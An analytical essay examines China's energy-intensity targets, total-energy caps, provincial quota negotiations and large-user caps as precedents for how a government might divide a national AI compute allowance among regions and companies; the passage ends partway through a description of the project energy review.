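# China's energy quotas and industrial capacity cuts as precedents for dividing a compute allowance

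## How Beijing sets targets and why they bear on a compute limit

Since 2006 China's central government has set national targets for saving energy and divided them among the provinces, which pass shares down to cities and counties. In 2016 it added a binding cap on the country's total energy use. The same year it began closing steel mills and coal mines by quota, and it let firms build new capacity only if they retired old capacity. Chinese officials call the combination of an energy-efficiency target and a cap on total energy use "dual control". Since 2024 they have also used the term for carbon emissions, so it has to be written in full as "dual control of energy" or "dual control of carbon".

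Suppose a country had a fixed compute allowance, a limit on the AI computing capacity it may hold or use, which it had either accepted in a treaty or adopted alone. Its government would have to divide the allowance among regions, companies, government agencies and university researchers. How could it do this, and what does China's record with energy, steel and coal show about the options? That record has little bearing on whether a country should have such a limit.

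China faced a similar problem. Every province wanted to grow, growth took energy, and each province knew more about its own factories than Beijing did. An AI company asking for a larger share of chips would likewise know more about its needs than the agency holding the allowance, and would have a reason to exaggerate them. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because much of the Chinese system depends on the Communist Party's control over officials' careers. A government without that control would need another way to enforce its targets.

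### Five-year plans and binding targets

China's five-year plans set the direction of its economic and social policy. The State Council, the cabinet under the premier, drafts each plan, and the National People's Congress, the national legislature, approves it. Drafting of the plan adopted in 2021 began as early as 2018, according to Beijing Review, a state-run magazine. The current plan, the fifteenth, covers 2026 to 2030 and came out in March 2026. Narrower plans for single subjects follow the main one. Patel and Liu (2026), in *Interactive*, a tracker for the climate news site Carbon Brief, counted 72 five-year plans that China had published by September 2026.

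The main plan contains a table of numerical goals, each marked since 2006 as either binding or indicative. Wang (2016), in *2 targets encourage green development*, reported how Xu Shaoshi, then the country's top planning official, explained the difference. A binding target assigns tasks to particular government departments and regional governments, which must complete them or have their officials' performance re-evaluated. An indicative target is closer to a forecast that policy is meant to support. chinapolicy, in *why 5 year plans*, adds that binding targets cover matters where the state itself does the work or allocates the resources, such as infrastructure, public services and the environment.

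The plan for 2006 to 2010 made economic growth of 7.5% a year an indicative target and a 20% cut in energy use per unit of GDP a binding one, according to the indicator table in China Securities Journal's *“十一五”时期经济社会发展的主要指标* (2006). On paper, a governor could miss the growth target without penalty but had to meet the energy target, though in practice few governors stopped caring about growth. Binding targets have since become less common. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, counts 33 main indicators in the 2016–2020 plan, almost 60% of them binding, and 21 in the current plan, about a third of them binding.

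### Who can give orders to whom

The levels of government below the State Council that matter here are provinces, cities (officially prefectures or municipalities) and counties. "Province" also includes the largest municipalities, such as Shanghai, and autonomous regions, such as Xinjiang. Governors report to the State Council, mayors to governors, and county heads to mayors.

Two ministries administer most of the quota system. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning ministry and descends directly from the command economy's State Planning Commission. It divides the energy targets and checks whether provinces meet them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles the details of industrial energy saving and writes the rules under which steelmakers swap old capacity for new.

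Neither ministry can give a governor an order, because ministries and provinces hold equal rank and only the State Council can command a province, according to *China*, a World Bank history of Chinese energy-efficiency policy (De Gouvello, Taylor and Song, 2021). The NDRC therefore negotiates each province's target with its government and submits it to the State Council for approval. Within a province, the planning office likewise takes guidance from the NDRC but answers to its own governor, who has a personal stake in what the office reports. The State Council saw the danger in this conflict of interest and made specific efforts from 2006 on to keep the statistics bureau's reporting line independent of local leaders.

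### Why an official's career depends on the numbers

According to *China's Energy Reduction Policy System*, China appraised local officials before 2006 mainly on GDP growth, which encouraged them to invest in showpiece projects and neglect energy saving. Steel, cement and aluminium plants multiplied, and energy use per unit of GDP rose by 10.7% between 2003 and 2005.

Beijing responded by adding energy to officials' appraisals. Under the target responsibility system, a higher level of government assigns a numerical target to the level below and judges named officials by the result. Jin, Kuramochi and Asuka (2013), in *Energy and CO2 Intensity Reduction Policies in China*, trace the system's use for energy to a 2006 State Council document that allocated the plan's binding targets to local governments.

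Each year the NDRC scores every province out of 100. In the 2006–2010 scheme that de Gouvello and colleagues describe, 40 points were for meeting the energy targets, with extra points for exceeding them, and 60 were for carrying out energy-saving measures. A province that scored below 60 failed and had to send the State Council a written corrective plan, and Beijing could stop approving large energy-intensive projects there. Its officials became ineligible for awards and honorary titles however well they had done on everything else, a rule known as the "one-vote veto". Officials who reported false statistics could lose their posts.

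Losing an award matters to an ambitious governor because the senior Party officials who read the scorecard also have a say in the governor's next job. Provincial people's congresses formally elect governors, but as Jin and colleagues point out, Party committees choose whom to recommend and senior Party officials must approve the choice. A governor therefore cannot get around those officials by appealing to voters. A freeze on new projects further damages the governor's record by slowing local growth. Heilmann and Melton argue in *规划* ("Planning") that Chinese plans travel down the administrative hierarchy, but the Party's evaluation of officials determines how well the plans work.

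The evidence on how much pressure local officials feel to meet their energy targets is partly indirect. Jin and colleagues describe the rules and penalties but do not count the governors who lost a promotion over energy. Officials' behaviour is stronger evidence. In 2010, with the deadline close, some local authorities illegally cut off electricity to bring their figures down, which is hard to explain unless they feared missing the target. *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* (2020) finds that defects in the target system push disgruntled local officials either into drastic measures of this sort or into shirking and faking their performance data.

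The government has kept the method but changed what it measures. Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026) summarises rules that make a province's carbon results a key reference in evaluating and appointing its leaders. MERICS expects those leaders to keep putting economic indicators first unless they see their counterparts elsewhere punished. That seems a fair reading, because each target competes with all the others that leaders are judged on.

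### The units

Chinese statistics convert coal, oil and electricity into tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) so that they can be added together. One tce is 7 million kilocalories, or about 8.1 megawatt-hours. A business that uses more than 10,000 tce a year counts as a "key energy-using enterprise" and has to report its use to the state. A data centre that drew a little over 9 megawatts around the clock would exceed that threshold, counting electricity at its heat value.

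**Total energy consumption** is all the energy a place uses in a year. A city that gets 600,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) from coal and 400,000 tce from other sources consumes 1 million tce, or 1 Mtce. China used about 4,300 Mtce in 2015.

**Energy intensity** is total energy consumption divided by GDP. In 2005 China used 1.22 tce for every 10,000 yuan of GDP, so a 20% cut meant reaching about 0.98 by 2010.

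The cut did not require China to use less energy. Multiply intensity by GDP and you get total consumption:

energy use = energy intensity × GDP

China's GDP in 2005 was 18.2 trillion yuan, which at 1.22 tce per 10,000 yuan implies energy use of about 2.22 billion tce. The plan expected GDP of 26.1 trillion yuan in 2010, at constant prices, which at the target intensity of 0.98 implies about 2.55 billion tce. If China had met both figures exactly, it would have used roughly 15% more energy in 2010 than in 2005, and faster growth would have allowed a larger rise.

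**Capacity** is what a plant could produce in a year, and **output** is what it actually produces. A steel mill with a capacity of 5 million tonnes might have an output of 4 million. If its owner scraps a furnace that stood idle all year, capacity falls but output stays the same. The same distinction applies to computing. Ten thousand AI chips have a capacity of 240,000 chip-hours a day, but if they are busy 60% of the time, their output is 144,000.

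### Three things a quota can limit

A quota can limit a stock, a flow or a ratio, and a good deal follows from the choice.

A stock is what exists at a given moment, such as the blast furnaces in a province or the AI chips in a country. Steel capacity is a stock, even though it is measured in tonnes per year like a rate, because the quota applies to the plant and doesn't limit how much of its capacity the owner uses. In principle, an inspector can check a stock on any day by counting.

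A flow is the amount people use or make over a period, such as the energy burned, steel poured or chip-hours run in a year. Checking a flow requires meters or records that cover the whole period.

A ratio target, such as one for energy intensity, limits a flow per unit of economic output. A compute version might limit a firm's chip-hours per unit of revenue. A ratio leaves room for growth because anyone who produces more may also use more, but for the same reason it doesn't cap total use. It also requires accurate figures for both quantities, since a province can improve its reported energy intensity by overstating its GDP as easily as by understating its coal use.

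From 2016, China combined the two kinds of target. Its plan for 2016 to 2020 called for a 15% cut in energy intensity, which is a ratio, and for total consumption below 5 billion tce, which is a flow. Which limit was tighter depended on economic growth. Starting from 4.3 billion tce in 2015, a 15% cut in intensity would bring consumption to almost exactly 5 billion tce in 2020 if the economy grew by 6.5% a year. At 8% growth, China would use about 5.4 billion tce if it only just met the intensity target, and so would break the cap. At 5% growth, it would use under 4.7 billion tce, and the cap would have little effect.

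### The targets by date

| Plan period | National target for energy intensity | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 20% cut | No national cap on total energy use |
| 2011–2015 | 16% cut | Guidance caps on total energy use by province, not binding |
| 2016–2020 | 15% cut | Binding cap of 5 billion tce on total energy use; steel and coal closures by quota from 2016 |
| 2021–2025 | 13.5% cut | No figure for total energy use in the plan's outline |
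| 2026–2030 | No binding target | Binding 17% cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP |

By the official statistics that de Gouvello and colleagues use, energy intensity fell by 19.1% in the first of these periods, just short of the target, and by 18.4% in the second, comfortably past it. In the third it fell by 13.2% against a target of 15%, according to Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) in *China's Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control*. Yet Dialogue Earth's *Without a carbon cap, you can't provide strong support* reported from the official yearbook that the country stayed under its cap on total energy. China could miss the intensity target and still meet the cap because its economy grew slowly enough. With a 13.2% fall in intensity, consumption stays below 5 billion tce only if growth averages about 6% a year or less, and the pandemic had slowed the economy in 2020.

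The government is shifting its targets from energy to carbon and, so far, has returned to the older kind of national target, which limits intensity but not the total. Patel (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that the plan for 2026 to 2030 drops the binding goal for energy intensity and makes carbon intensity the central goal, without setting a figure for total emissions. Provinces do face a limit on the total, since the scoring rules that Xinhua describes include total emissions among the requirements each province must meet.

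## Dividing the energy targets among provinces

The NDRC used a different method in each of three successive plans to turn one national percentage into 31 provincial ones. In 2006 it let the provinces propose their own figures and bargained with those that bid low. In 2011 it sorted them into five groups. In 2016 it kept much the same groups but also gave every province except Tibet an increment quota, the amount by which the province could raise its yearly energy use over the five years of the plan.

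### 2006: provinces name their own figures

Fifteen provinces proposed cutting energy intensity by 20%, the same as the national target, according to Genia Kostka and Coraline Goron's *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China*. Twelve proposed less and four proposed more. The NDRC asked the twelve to match the national target or at least move towards it, and all except Tibet did. On the final list, 20 provinces had a target of exactly 20%, so about five of the twelve must have raised their targets to 20%.

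The NDRC did not challenge the provinces that bid high. Jilin offered 30%, and Shanxi and Inner Mongolia offered 25% each. According to Jin and colleagues, neither the provinces nor the NDRC realised what such targets would involve, and the NDRC later had to lower all three to 22%. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Indicators of Energy Consumption in the Eleventh Five-year Plan by Region* lists only the lowered figures, so the official results do not show the original bids. Provinces may have seen little risk in bidding high at the time. Tang (2006), in slides for a conference that November, complained that some local governments treated GDP growth as a hard target and energy saving as a soft one.

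The final targets bore little relation to how much energy each province used per unit of GDP. In 2005 Ningxia used 4.14 tce for every 10,000 yuan of GDP and Beijing used 0.80, yet both had to cut that figure by 20%. Guangdong, at 0.79, had to cut it by only 16%. The same percentage is unlikely to have been right for both Ningxia and Beijing, though Ningxia's target needn't have been five times Beijing's, because a high intensity can reflect a lot of heavy industry as well as old, wasteful plants. Xie Zhenhua, a deputy head of the NDRC, conceded in September 2010 that the targets might not have taken enough account of local conditions.

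### 2011: five groups

By the end of 2010 the provinces had learned to ask for low targets. That December Guangdong sent Beijing a public letter pointing out that its energy intensity was already only 60% of the national average. Ningxia asked for a reduction target of 2.1%. Inner Mongolia wanted planners to allow for its heavy industry. Shandong noted that half of the 14 million tonnes of fertiliser it made each year went to other provinces, so it was using its own energy to supply their farms.

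Central and western provinces said that the east had grown rich on their cheap energy and labour, and that it was now their turn. Eastern provinces replied that they already used energy efficiently and that savings would cost less further west. Both arguments had merit, so each province's target, a single number, had to reflect both who ought to bear the burden and where savings were cheapest.

According to Jin and colleagues, each province submitted a figure and the NDRC sent back an adjusted one. They repeated this exchange before the province submitted a final figure for the National People's Congress to approve. Kostka and Goron quote two Chinese analysts, Feng and Yuan, who observed that because both sides knew another round was coming, provinces kept their first offers low and the central government kept something in reserve. Opening with an honest estimate would therefore have put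 a province at a disadvantage.

In State Council document 26 of 2011, the cabinet listed what the division should take into account: level of development, industrial structure, potential for saving, environmental capacity and the national layout of industry. It gave no weights and no formula. The groups came out like this:

| Cut in energy intensity, 2011–2015 | Provinces |
|---|---|
| 18% | Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Guangdong |
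| 17% | Beijing, Hebei, Liaoning, Shandong |
| 16% | Twelve, mostly in central China and the north-east |
| 15% | Inner Mongolia, Guangxi, Guizhou, Yunnan, Gansu, Ningxia |
| 10% | Hainan, Tibet, Qinghai, Xinjiang |

The NDRC had circulated draft targets to provincial planning offices by March 2011. *Target Allocation for China's Provinces* (Ohshita and Price, 2011) reproduces the draft. The final targets, listed in a results table posted by Guizhou's planning commission, match it for all 31 provinces, so any effect lobbying had on the targets came before March. Guangdong's letter had no visible effect, since the province moved from one of the easiest targets in 2006 to the hardest group in 2011. Ningxia received a target of 15%.

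All these targets limited energy intensity but not total energy use. In 2011 the cabinet planned to divide a target for total consumption among the provinces as well. The Guizhou table shows an early attempt, a limit on each province's average energy growth in 2014 and 2015. The limit was 2.2% a year for Shandong and 6.0% for Hainan. These limits were the forerunners of the increment quotas.

### 2016: a quota for growth in energy use

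The State Council issued the next division in December 2016, almost a year into the new plan. Annex 1 of State Council document 74 of 2016 lists the cut in energy intensity each province had to make by 2020, the energy it used in 2015, and its increment quota. A province's 2015 use plus its quota gives its cap for 2020. Shandong, for example, used 379 Mtce in 2015 and could add 41, so its cap was about 420 Mtce.

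The intensity cuts again fell into five groups. Eight provinces had to cut by 17%, eight by 16%, five by 15%, six by 14% and four by 10%. The quotas varied much more. Shanghai could increase its energy use by 8.5% over the five years and Hainan by 34%.

The last two columns of the following table do not come from the annex. They follow from its figures by simple arithmetic.

| Province | Energy use in 2015 (Mtce) | Increment quota (Mtce) | Quota as share of 2015 use | Required cut in intensity | Growth at which both targets bind | Cut needed if GDP grows 8% a year |
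|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 68.5 | 8.0 | 12% | 17% | 6.1% a year | 24% |
| Jiangsu | 302.4 | 34.8 | 12% | 17% | 6.1% a year | 24% |
| Shandong | 379.5 | 40.7 | 11% | 17% | 5.9% a year | 25% |
| Ningxia | 54.1 | 15.0 | 28% | 14% | 8.2% a year | 14% |
| Xinjiang | 156.5 | 35.4 | 23% | 10% | 6.4% a year | 17% |

### Which of the two targets binds

A province with both targets faces two limits on the energy it may use in 2020. Call its 2015 energy use E, its increment quota q, its required cut in intensity c, and the factor by which its GDP grows over the five years G. The cap allows it to use

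E + q

and the intensity target allows it to use

E × (1 − c) × G

The first limit stays put whatever the economy does, while the second rises with GDP. They are equal when

G = (1 + q/E) / (1 − c)

For Jiangsu this is (1 + 34.8/302.4) / (1 − 0.17), or about 1.34, which means growth of 6.1% a year for five years. At that rate the two targets allow the same energy use. If Jiangsu grows faster, the cap is the tighter limit. At 8% a year, the intensity target alone would let it use 369 Mtce in 2020, but the cap limits it to 337, so it would have to cut intensity by 24% instead of 17%. If it grows more slowly than 6.1%, the intensity target is tighter. At 4% a year, it may use only about 305 Mtce, barely more than in 2015, so it can't use most of its increment quota.

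Ningxia's break-even rate is 8.2%, so the cap would constrain it only if its economy grew faster than that. Xinjiang's rate of 6.4% is close to Jiangsu's, but its targets are easier, because at 6.4% growth Xinjiang has to cut intensity by 10% and Jiangsu by more than 17%. The break-even rate is only the growth rate at which one limit becomes stricter than the other, so the final column of the table is a better guide to how hard the targets are.

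China's break-even rate is about 6.5% a year, the same as the growth target in the plan for 2016 to 2020. Of the 30 provinces with quotas, 27 have rates between 5.9% and 7.2%. Shanghai's is lower, and Ningxia's and Hainan's are higher. The NDRC published no formula, but this clustering is probably not a coincidence. It is what one would expect if the NDRC had taken each province's intensity target, assumed growth of 6% or 7%, and worked out how much extra energy the province would need. If so, the quota was mostly a safeguard against growth faster than the plan assumed, and did not reflect a separate judgment about what each province deserved.

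Many provinces intended to grow faster. Kostka and Goron report growth targets for the period of 7.5% a year in Shandong and 8.5% in Hunan. If the provinces had hit these targets, the cap would have forced Shandong to cut intensity by about 23% instead of 17%, and Hunan by 23% instead of 16%. Their governors had therefore promised their superiors to meet growth targets and energy caps that were very hard to meet together. The cap made this conflict much worse than the intensity target had.

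### Why the provincial caps exceed the national cap

If the provinces meet their energy intensity targets, the country should slightly exceed its own. If every province grew at the same rate and just met its target, national energy intensity would fall by 15.7%, the average of the provincial cuts weighted by energy use. The margin would shrink if provinces like Ningxia grew faster than the rest, because more of the country's GDP would then come from places that use a lot of energy to produce it. This was a worry under the previous plan. Kostka and Goron cite a calculation that the national cut would have been 14.9% instead of 16% if the provinces had achieved the growth they were aiming for between 2011 and 2015.

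The 30 provincial quotas for growth in energy use add up to exactly 680 Mtce, which is within the roughly 700 Mtce of growth that the national cap allowed. Because the total is so round, the NDRC probably set it first and then divided it among the provinces, keeping back about 20 Mtce as a margin or for Tibet, which has no figure in the annex.

But the 2015 baselines in the same annex add up to 4,473 Mtce, while China used only about 4,300 that year according to national statistics. With the increments added to these baselines, the provincial caps total 5,153 Mtce, 3% more than the national cap of 5,000, so on paper every province could have stayed within its cap while the country exceeded the national one. The excess is about as much energy as Xinjiang used in 2015.

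The discrepancy arises because provincial statistics departments and the national statistics bureau each produce their own totals. It was already large before anyone had a binding cap. Jin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Guan and others, which found a gap of 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between the national figure for China's emissions and the sum of the local figures.

Several things contribute to the gap. Local statistics offices calculate their totals in different ways, and Kostka and Goron found that the offices rely on companies to report their own energy use. The head of one city's economic bureau told the researchers that he could not verify companies' reports because he had neither detailed company data nor benchmarks for each industry. Jin and colleagues add that local governments have trouble getting energy data from large state-owned companies, over which they have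 no authority. That problem would tend to make provincial totals too low, but the 2015 totals were too high, so something else must have outweighed it. One possible cause is double counting of fuel or power that crosses provincial borders. Provinces also had a motive to report high baselines, because each province's cap was its baseline plus its quota, but this can't have started the gap, which existed years before the caps.

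Statisticians also revise old figures. When the NDRC set the first targets, Jilin's energy intensity for 2005 was recorded as 1.65 tce per 10,000 yuan, but in the bureau's later table it is 1.47. The national figure for the same year was revised up from 1.22 to 1.276. If a target is a percentage cut from 2005, revising the 2005 figure changes the energy intensity that must be reached. Jin and colleagues cite such revisions to explain how the country could miss its 2010 target when almost every province had met its own.

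The excess of 153 Mtce may only reflect a difference in bookkeeping. If the provinces continue to report about 173 Mtce more than the national bureau, provincial energy use of 5,153 Mtce corresponds to a national figure of about 4,980 Mtce, just inside the country's cap. But the excess is real if the provincial figures are more accurate, and nobody could rule that out in 2016. *Equity-efficiency trade-off in China's energy capping policy* (Guo, Du and Wei, 2019) lists the quality of energy statistics and the inconsistent goals of central and local governments among the main obstacles to the cap. The State Council evidently knew about the problem with the statistics, because it told officials to make sure that they broadly reconciled in the same document that set the caps.

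A compute allowance could quickly run into this problem if a government set the national limit from import records and each company's limit from the company's own count of its chips, because the company limits might well add up to more than the national one. Settling on one way of counting before handing out quotas would be safer.

### A formula from Berkeley

Chinese planners could have calculated the provincial targets instead of negotiating them. In March 2011, two researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and one at the NDRC's own Energy Research Institute published a method for doing so in *Target Allocation Methodology for China's Provinces* (Ohshita, Price and Tian, 2011). The paper adapts the "Triptych" approach, so named because it treats three parts of the economy separately. The European Union had used this approach to divide its emissions target under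 the Kyoto Protocol among its then 15 members.

The method first uses the national intensity target and an assumed rate of GDP growth to calculate how much energy China may use in the final year of the plan. It then splits that total into industrial, residential and other energy, and estimates how much of each type each province should use.

For industry, which used 71% of the country's energy in 2007, Ohshita and colleagues sorted the provinces into three groups by how fast their industrial energy use had been growing, then sorted them again by how much energy their industries used per yuan of value added. The first sorting determines a province's growth rate and the second its saving rate, which is higher where industry is more energy-intensive. The province's allowance grows each year by the growth rate minus the saving rate. Sichuan, in the middle group both times, had a growth rate of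 7.8% a year and a saving rate of 5.5%, so its industrial energy use could rise by 2.3% a year.

For homes, by contrast, every province's energy use per person, adjusted for the weather, moves in a straight line towards 562 kilograms of coal equivalent in 2050, which is what the average person in Japan used at home in 2005. The aim is for people in poor provinces to eventually be as comfortable as people in rich ones. The "other energy" category covers transport, services and farming. Poorer provinces get some extra growth in this category, partly to encourage them to develop services instead of heavy industry.

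The analyst adds the three allowances to get each province's total, divides that by projected GDP to get its energy intensity, and compares the result with the starting year's intensity to get its target. If the provincial totals don't add up to the national one, the analyst adjusts the growth and saving rates and repeats the calculation until they do. The 2016 caps lacked this last step.

Ohshita and colleagues ran three main versions. The first used past growth and the potential for saving, as described above. The second assumed that all provinces' energy use would grow equally but kept the different rates of saving. In the third, the allowances for industry and other energy depended only on GDP per person, with the richer provinces saving more. When China chose a national target of 16%, Ohshita and Price recalculated the results and set them beside the NDRC's figures. Six provinces show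 the range:

| Province | Official target | Past growth and saving potential | Equal growth and saving potential | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | 18% | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Shandong | 17% | 17% | 16% | 19% |
| Sichuan | 16% | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| Jiangxi | 16% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Inner Mongolia | 15% | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Xinjiang | 10% | 16% | 15% | 12% |

No single rule fits the official targets. Guangdong's makes sense if rich provinces should do more, whatever they have already achieved. But that principle would have given Sichuan an easy target because it was poor, and it got 16%. Inner Mongolia had a high GDP per person and some of the most energy-intensive industry in the country. The NDRC gave it an easy target, although it would have had a hard one under all three versions. Ohshita and Price wonder whether planners had quietly designated some coal-rich provinces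 for heavy industry, but the government never said so.

The formula has its own problems. The best measure of how much energy a steelworks could save is its energy use per tonne of steel, compared with the best plants elsewhere. Ohshita and colleagues could find such data by province only for cement. For everything else they used energy per yuan of value added, which also varies with prices and product mix. When they tested this substitute on cement, the two measures put only 18 of 31 provinces in the same group (high, medium or low). An error rate like that would give quite a few provinces the wrong target, even though the calculation looks scientific.

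The result also depends heavily on GDP forecasts. All three versions assume that every province's economy grows at the same rate, which nobody expected. When Ohshita and colleagues let the growth rates differ, the targets varied very widely.

The formula also does not determine what is fair. Guangdong's target is 14% if it is based on how much energy the province could still save and 18% if it is based on how much the province can afford, and somebody has to choose between them. Because the method makes this choice explicit, a governor who dislikes his target can see which assumption produced it and dispute that assumption.

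### Neither fair nor efficient?

For their study, subtitled "Neither Fair nor Efficient", Kostka and Goron collected target documents from every level of government down to the county. They conducted 58 interviews with officials in Chenzhou (Hunan), Yancheng (Jiangsu) and Weifang (Shandong) in 2012, and added two interviews in 2019.

Kostka and Goron found that officials usually gave identical or nearly identical targets even to very different places. Of the 31 provincial targets in each period, 22 for 2011 to 2015 and 19 for 2016 to 2020 were within one percentage point of the national figure. Anhui and Fujian both received a target of 16% in 2011, though their economies were quite different. Leading officials in Anhui whom researchers interviewed in 2010 thought their target unreasonable and were inclined to put growth first. Kostka and Goron blame a shortage of reliable data and of staff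 able to use it. They also blame politics, because near-uniform targets let the officials who set them avoid quarrels with the places that would do worse if targets varied. In Weifang, industrial and farming counties each argued that they deserved the easier target, and the committee gave them almost the same one.

Much of this is convincing, but the evidence is stronger for cities and counties than for the NDRC. Kostka and Goron did their interviews in cities and counties, and they rely mainly on published targets, press reports and other researchers for the bargaining between Beijing and the provinces. Their count for 2016 also covers only the intensity targets. The increment quotas differed much more between provinces. If its economy grew 8% a year, a province had to cut intensity by anywhere from 10% (Hainan) to 26% (Shanghai) to meet both its targets. Kostka and Goron reply that absolute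 targets don't solve the problem, because local governments depend on factories to save energy and the factories have intensity targets. That is a fair criticism of how the quotas worked in practice, but it doesn't show that the NDRC treated all the provinces alike.

The case for groups is also stronger than the study suggests. Groups need less information than individual targets do, which is a serious advantage where officials can't check the data. A finely graded target based on bad figures may be less fair than a crude one. Ohshita and colleagues used groups too, because they didn't trust small differences in the provincial numbers, and the Europeans had done the same. A narrow range of targets is also easier to agree on. Ohshita and Price would have preferred a wider range but accept that the NDRC's was more politically feasible.

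*Provincial emission reduction quotas and costs in China under the carbon peak* (2026) compares rules for dividing a carbon emissions target and finds that richer provinces tend to favour efficiency and poorer ones equity, much as they did in 2011. A rule that mixed several criteria was the most equitable and the easiest to get provinces to accept, though it was not the cheapest.

The main weakness of the Chinese groups was that the NDRC never explained why each province was in its group. There may have been a good reason for Inner Mongolia's 15% target, but nobody outside the planning system knew it, so other provinces could only conclude that lobbying had worked. The NDRC could have kept its five groups and published the indicators it used to assign provinces to them. That would have answered most of the criticism with little extra work, though it would also have made it harder to favour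 particular provinces.

Kostka and Goron also heard the complaint that success brings a harder target next time, which a published rule would not have fixed. Officials called this "whipping the fast ox". Some local governments in Hunan admitted that they had deliberately saved less energy than they could in the first two plans, to keep easy savings for the third. Provinces could game the Berkeley method in a similar way, because its first variant gives a larger allowance to those whose industrial energy use has been growing fast. They could also game the 2016 caps, which start from each province's energy use in 2015. If a government announced that it would divide a compute allowance according to the chips each company held on some future date, companies would have a strong reason to buy as many as they could before then, so a date that had already passed would be better.

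## From provinces to cities, firms and data centres

In 2017 the Jiangsu provincial government, which runs a rich industrial province north of Shanghai, handed 30 Mtce of its 34.8 Mtce increment quota to its 13 cities. It kept back the other 4.8 Mtce, about 14%, and gave no reason. Each city also received a target for energy intensity. Six of the cities show the range:

| City | Increment quota, 2016–2020 (Mtce) | Required cut in intensity |
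|---|---|---|
| Suzhou | 6.26 | 18% |
| Nanjing | 4.42 | 18% |
| Xuzhou | 3.46 | 18% |
| Nantong | 2.24 | 17% |
| Lianyungang | 1.54 | 10% |
| Suqian | 0.47 | 10% |

Eleven of the 13 intensity targets were 17% or 18%, nearly uniform like those Kostka and Goron found elsewhere. The quotas varied far more, partly because the cities differ in size. Lianyungang and Suqian had the same easy intensity target, yet Lianyungang could add three times as much energy consumption as Suqian. One reason may be that the full provincial plan encouraged chemical companies to move away from the Yangtze and Lake Tai to industrial parks on the coast, where Lianyungang lies.

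It is hard to say how generous each quota was, because Jiangsu had no verified figure for each city's total energy use. The national statistics bureau had checked the province's total, but the province checked only energy use by each city's larger industrial firms. Officials took those firms' use as a provisional baseline and allowed for each city's stage of development and economic structure. They promised to adjust the quotas once the provincial statistics office had verified the cities' totals for 2015.

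This baseline left out homes, offices and small workshops, so it overstated the share of factory towns and understated the share of cities with more services. It also left the cities without a proper cap, because each knew how much energy it could add but not the total it had to stay under. A government dividing a compute allowance among regions would have the same trouble if it had good records for a few large cloud companies and poor ones for everyone else.

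Beijing also set yearly targets within the five-year ones. Jiangsu's growth quota for 2017 was 5.46 Mtce, and the province beat its targets, according to the Chinese government's *2017 年度各省（区、市）“双控”考核结果* (2018). Liyang, a county-level city in Jiangsu, gave 2017 targets to its towns and large firms. The Liyang Energy Conservation Office (2017) asked them to score their own performance by the end of December, and planned to visit every town but only some firms.

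### Norms for industries

Jiangsu divided its energy quota among its cities. In its plan, the government also promised to divide total energy use among the main industries, but the targets it listed for them were all norms, meaning amounts of energy per unit of product. Steelmakers had to cut their energy use from 560 kilograms of coal equivalent per tonne in 2015 to 540 in 2020, ethylene plants from 752 to 680, and makers of clinker, the kiln-baked ingredient of cement, from 109 to 95.

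Like any ratio target, a norm does not cap total use. At 540 kilograms per tonne, mills that make 5 million tonnes of steel use 2.7 Mtce. If they expand to 6 million tonnes, they use 3.24 Mtce and still meet the norm. The extra 0.54 Mtce, which is more than Suqian could add in five years, has to come out of some city's quota.

Norms, which limit the energy used per unit of product, are easier to check than the intensity targets for provinces and cities, because an engineer can measure both the energy a furnace uses and the steel it makes. By 2023 China had 108 mandatory national norms, according to a notice from the NDRC and the market regulator.

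In 2021 the government also set two efficiency levels for heavy industries, a minimum and a higher benchmark. It wanted more than 30% of capacity in those industries, and in data centres, to reach the benchmark by 2025. The official energy-saving plan requires new aluminium smelters to meet the benchmark from the start. Liu Manping, an economist at the NDRC's price-monitoring centre, argued in Economic Daily that officials should restrict the energy use of plants that stay below the minimum and fail to upgrade in time. Officials would then be using the efficiency levels to help decide which plants may use energy within the total set by each city's quota.

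### Caps for large energy users

China gave its largest energy users individual targets. The scheme began in 2006 with 1,008 enterprises in nine industries and expanded in 2011, according to the International Energy Agency's *China Top – 100 – 1 000 – 10 000 Initiative*. Officials negotiated a contract with each enterprise that set out how much energy it had to save. From 2016 they sorted the enterprises into three tiers and added caps on total energy use:

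| Tier | Yearly energy use in 2015 | Government in charge |
|---|---|---|
| "Hundred" | Above 3 Mtce | National |
| "Thousand" | 0.5 to 3 Mtce | Provincial |
| "Ten thousand" | 10,000 tce to 0.5 Mtce in industry; 5,000 tce to 0.5 Mtce for buildings, transport and public institutions | City |

National rules for large energy users, in force since May 2018, count energy by legal entity. A group that runs five plants through five subsidiaries counts as five users, and each might fall into a lower tier or below the threshold. AI companies could split their chips among subsidiaries in the same way if a compute allowance counted chips by legal entity.

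Guizhou, a poorer province in the south-west, published energy caps for 250 named users in its Development and Reform Commission's *贵州省重点用能单位“百千万”行动实施方案* (2018). The distiller of Moutai, China's best-known liquor, could use 120,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) in 2018 and 118,800 in 2020. A steelworks could use 2.16 million tce in 2018 and 2.15 million in 2020. Guizhou University, the only university on the list, had a cap of 7,400 tce for 2018.

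Officials set a yearly saving for each user, 600 tce in Moutai's case, and nearly every 2020 cap is the 2018 cap minus two years' savings. Many of the 2018 caps are round numbers, which suggests that officials estimated or negotiated them. The caps for all 250 users add up to 62.9 Mtce in 2018 and 62.3 Mtce in 2020. The province's energy use could grow by 18.5 Mtce over the five years, so at least from 2018 the province intended the growth to go to new plants and to users outside the list.

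But the commission did not issue the 2018 caps until 18 December of that year. Unless the firms already knew their figures, they had less than two weeks to act on them, which was too late to manage the yearly energy budget that Jiangsu wanted its large users to have. Jiangsu and Guizhou both attached the targets to a wider system of yearly reports, meters and energy audits, and that system may have had more effect than the caps.

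### The project energy review

A company that wanted to build something new faced a stricter test. Before construction it needed approval for the energy the project would use. The NDRC's 2023 rules set out the procedure, which the NDRC revised in 2025 to include carbon:

1. The company writes a report estimating the project's yearly energy use. It has to compare its design with alternatives and with other plants in the industry, and work out how the project would affect the local energy targets. It vouches for the report in writing and promises not to split the project to avoid review.
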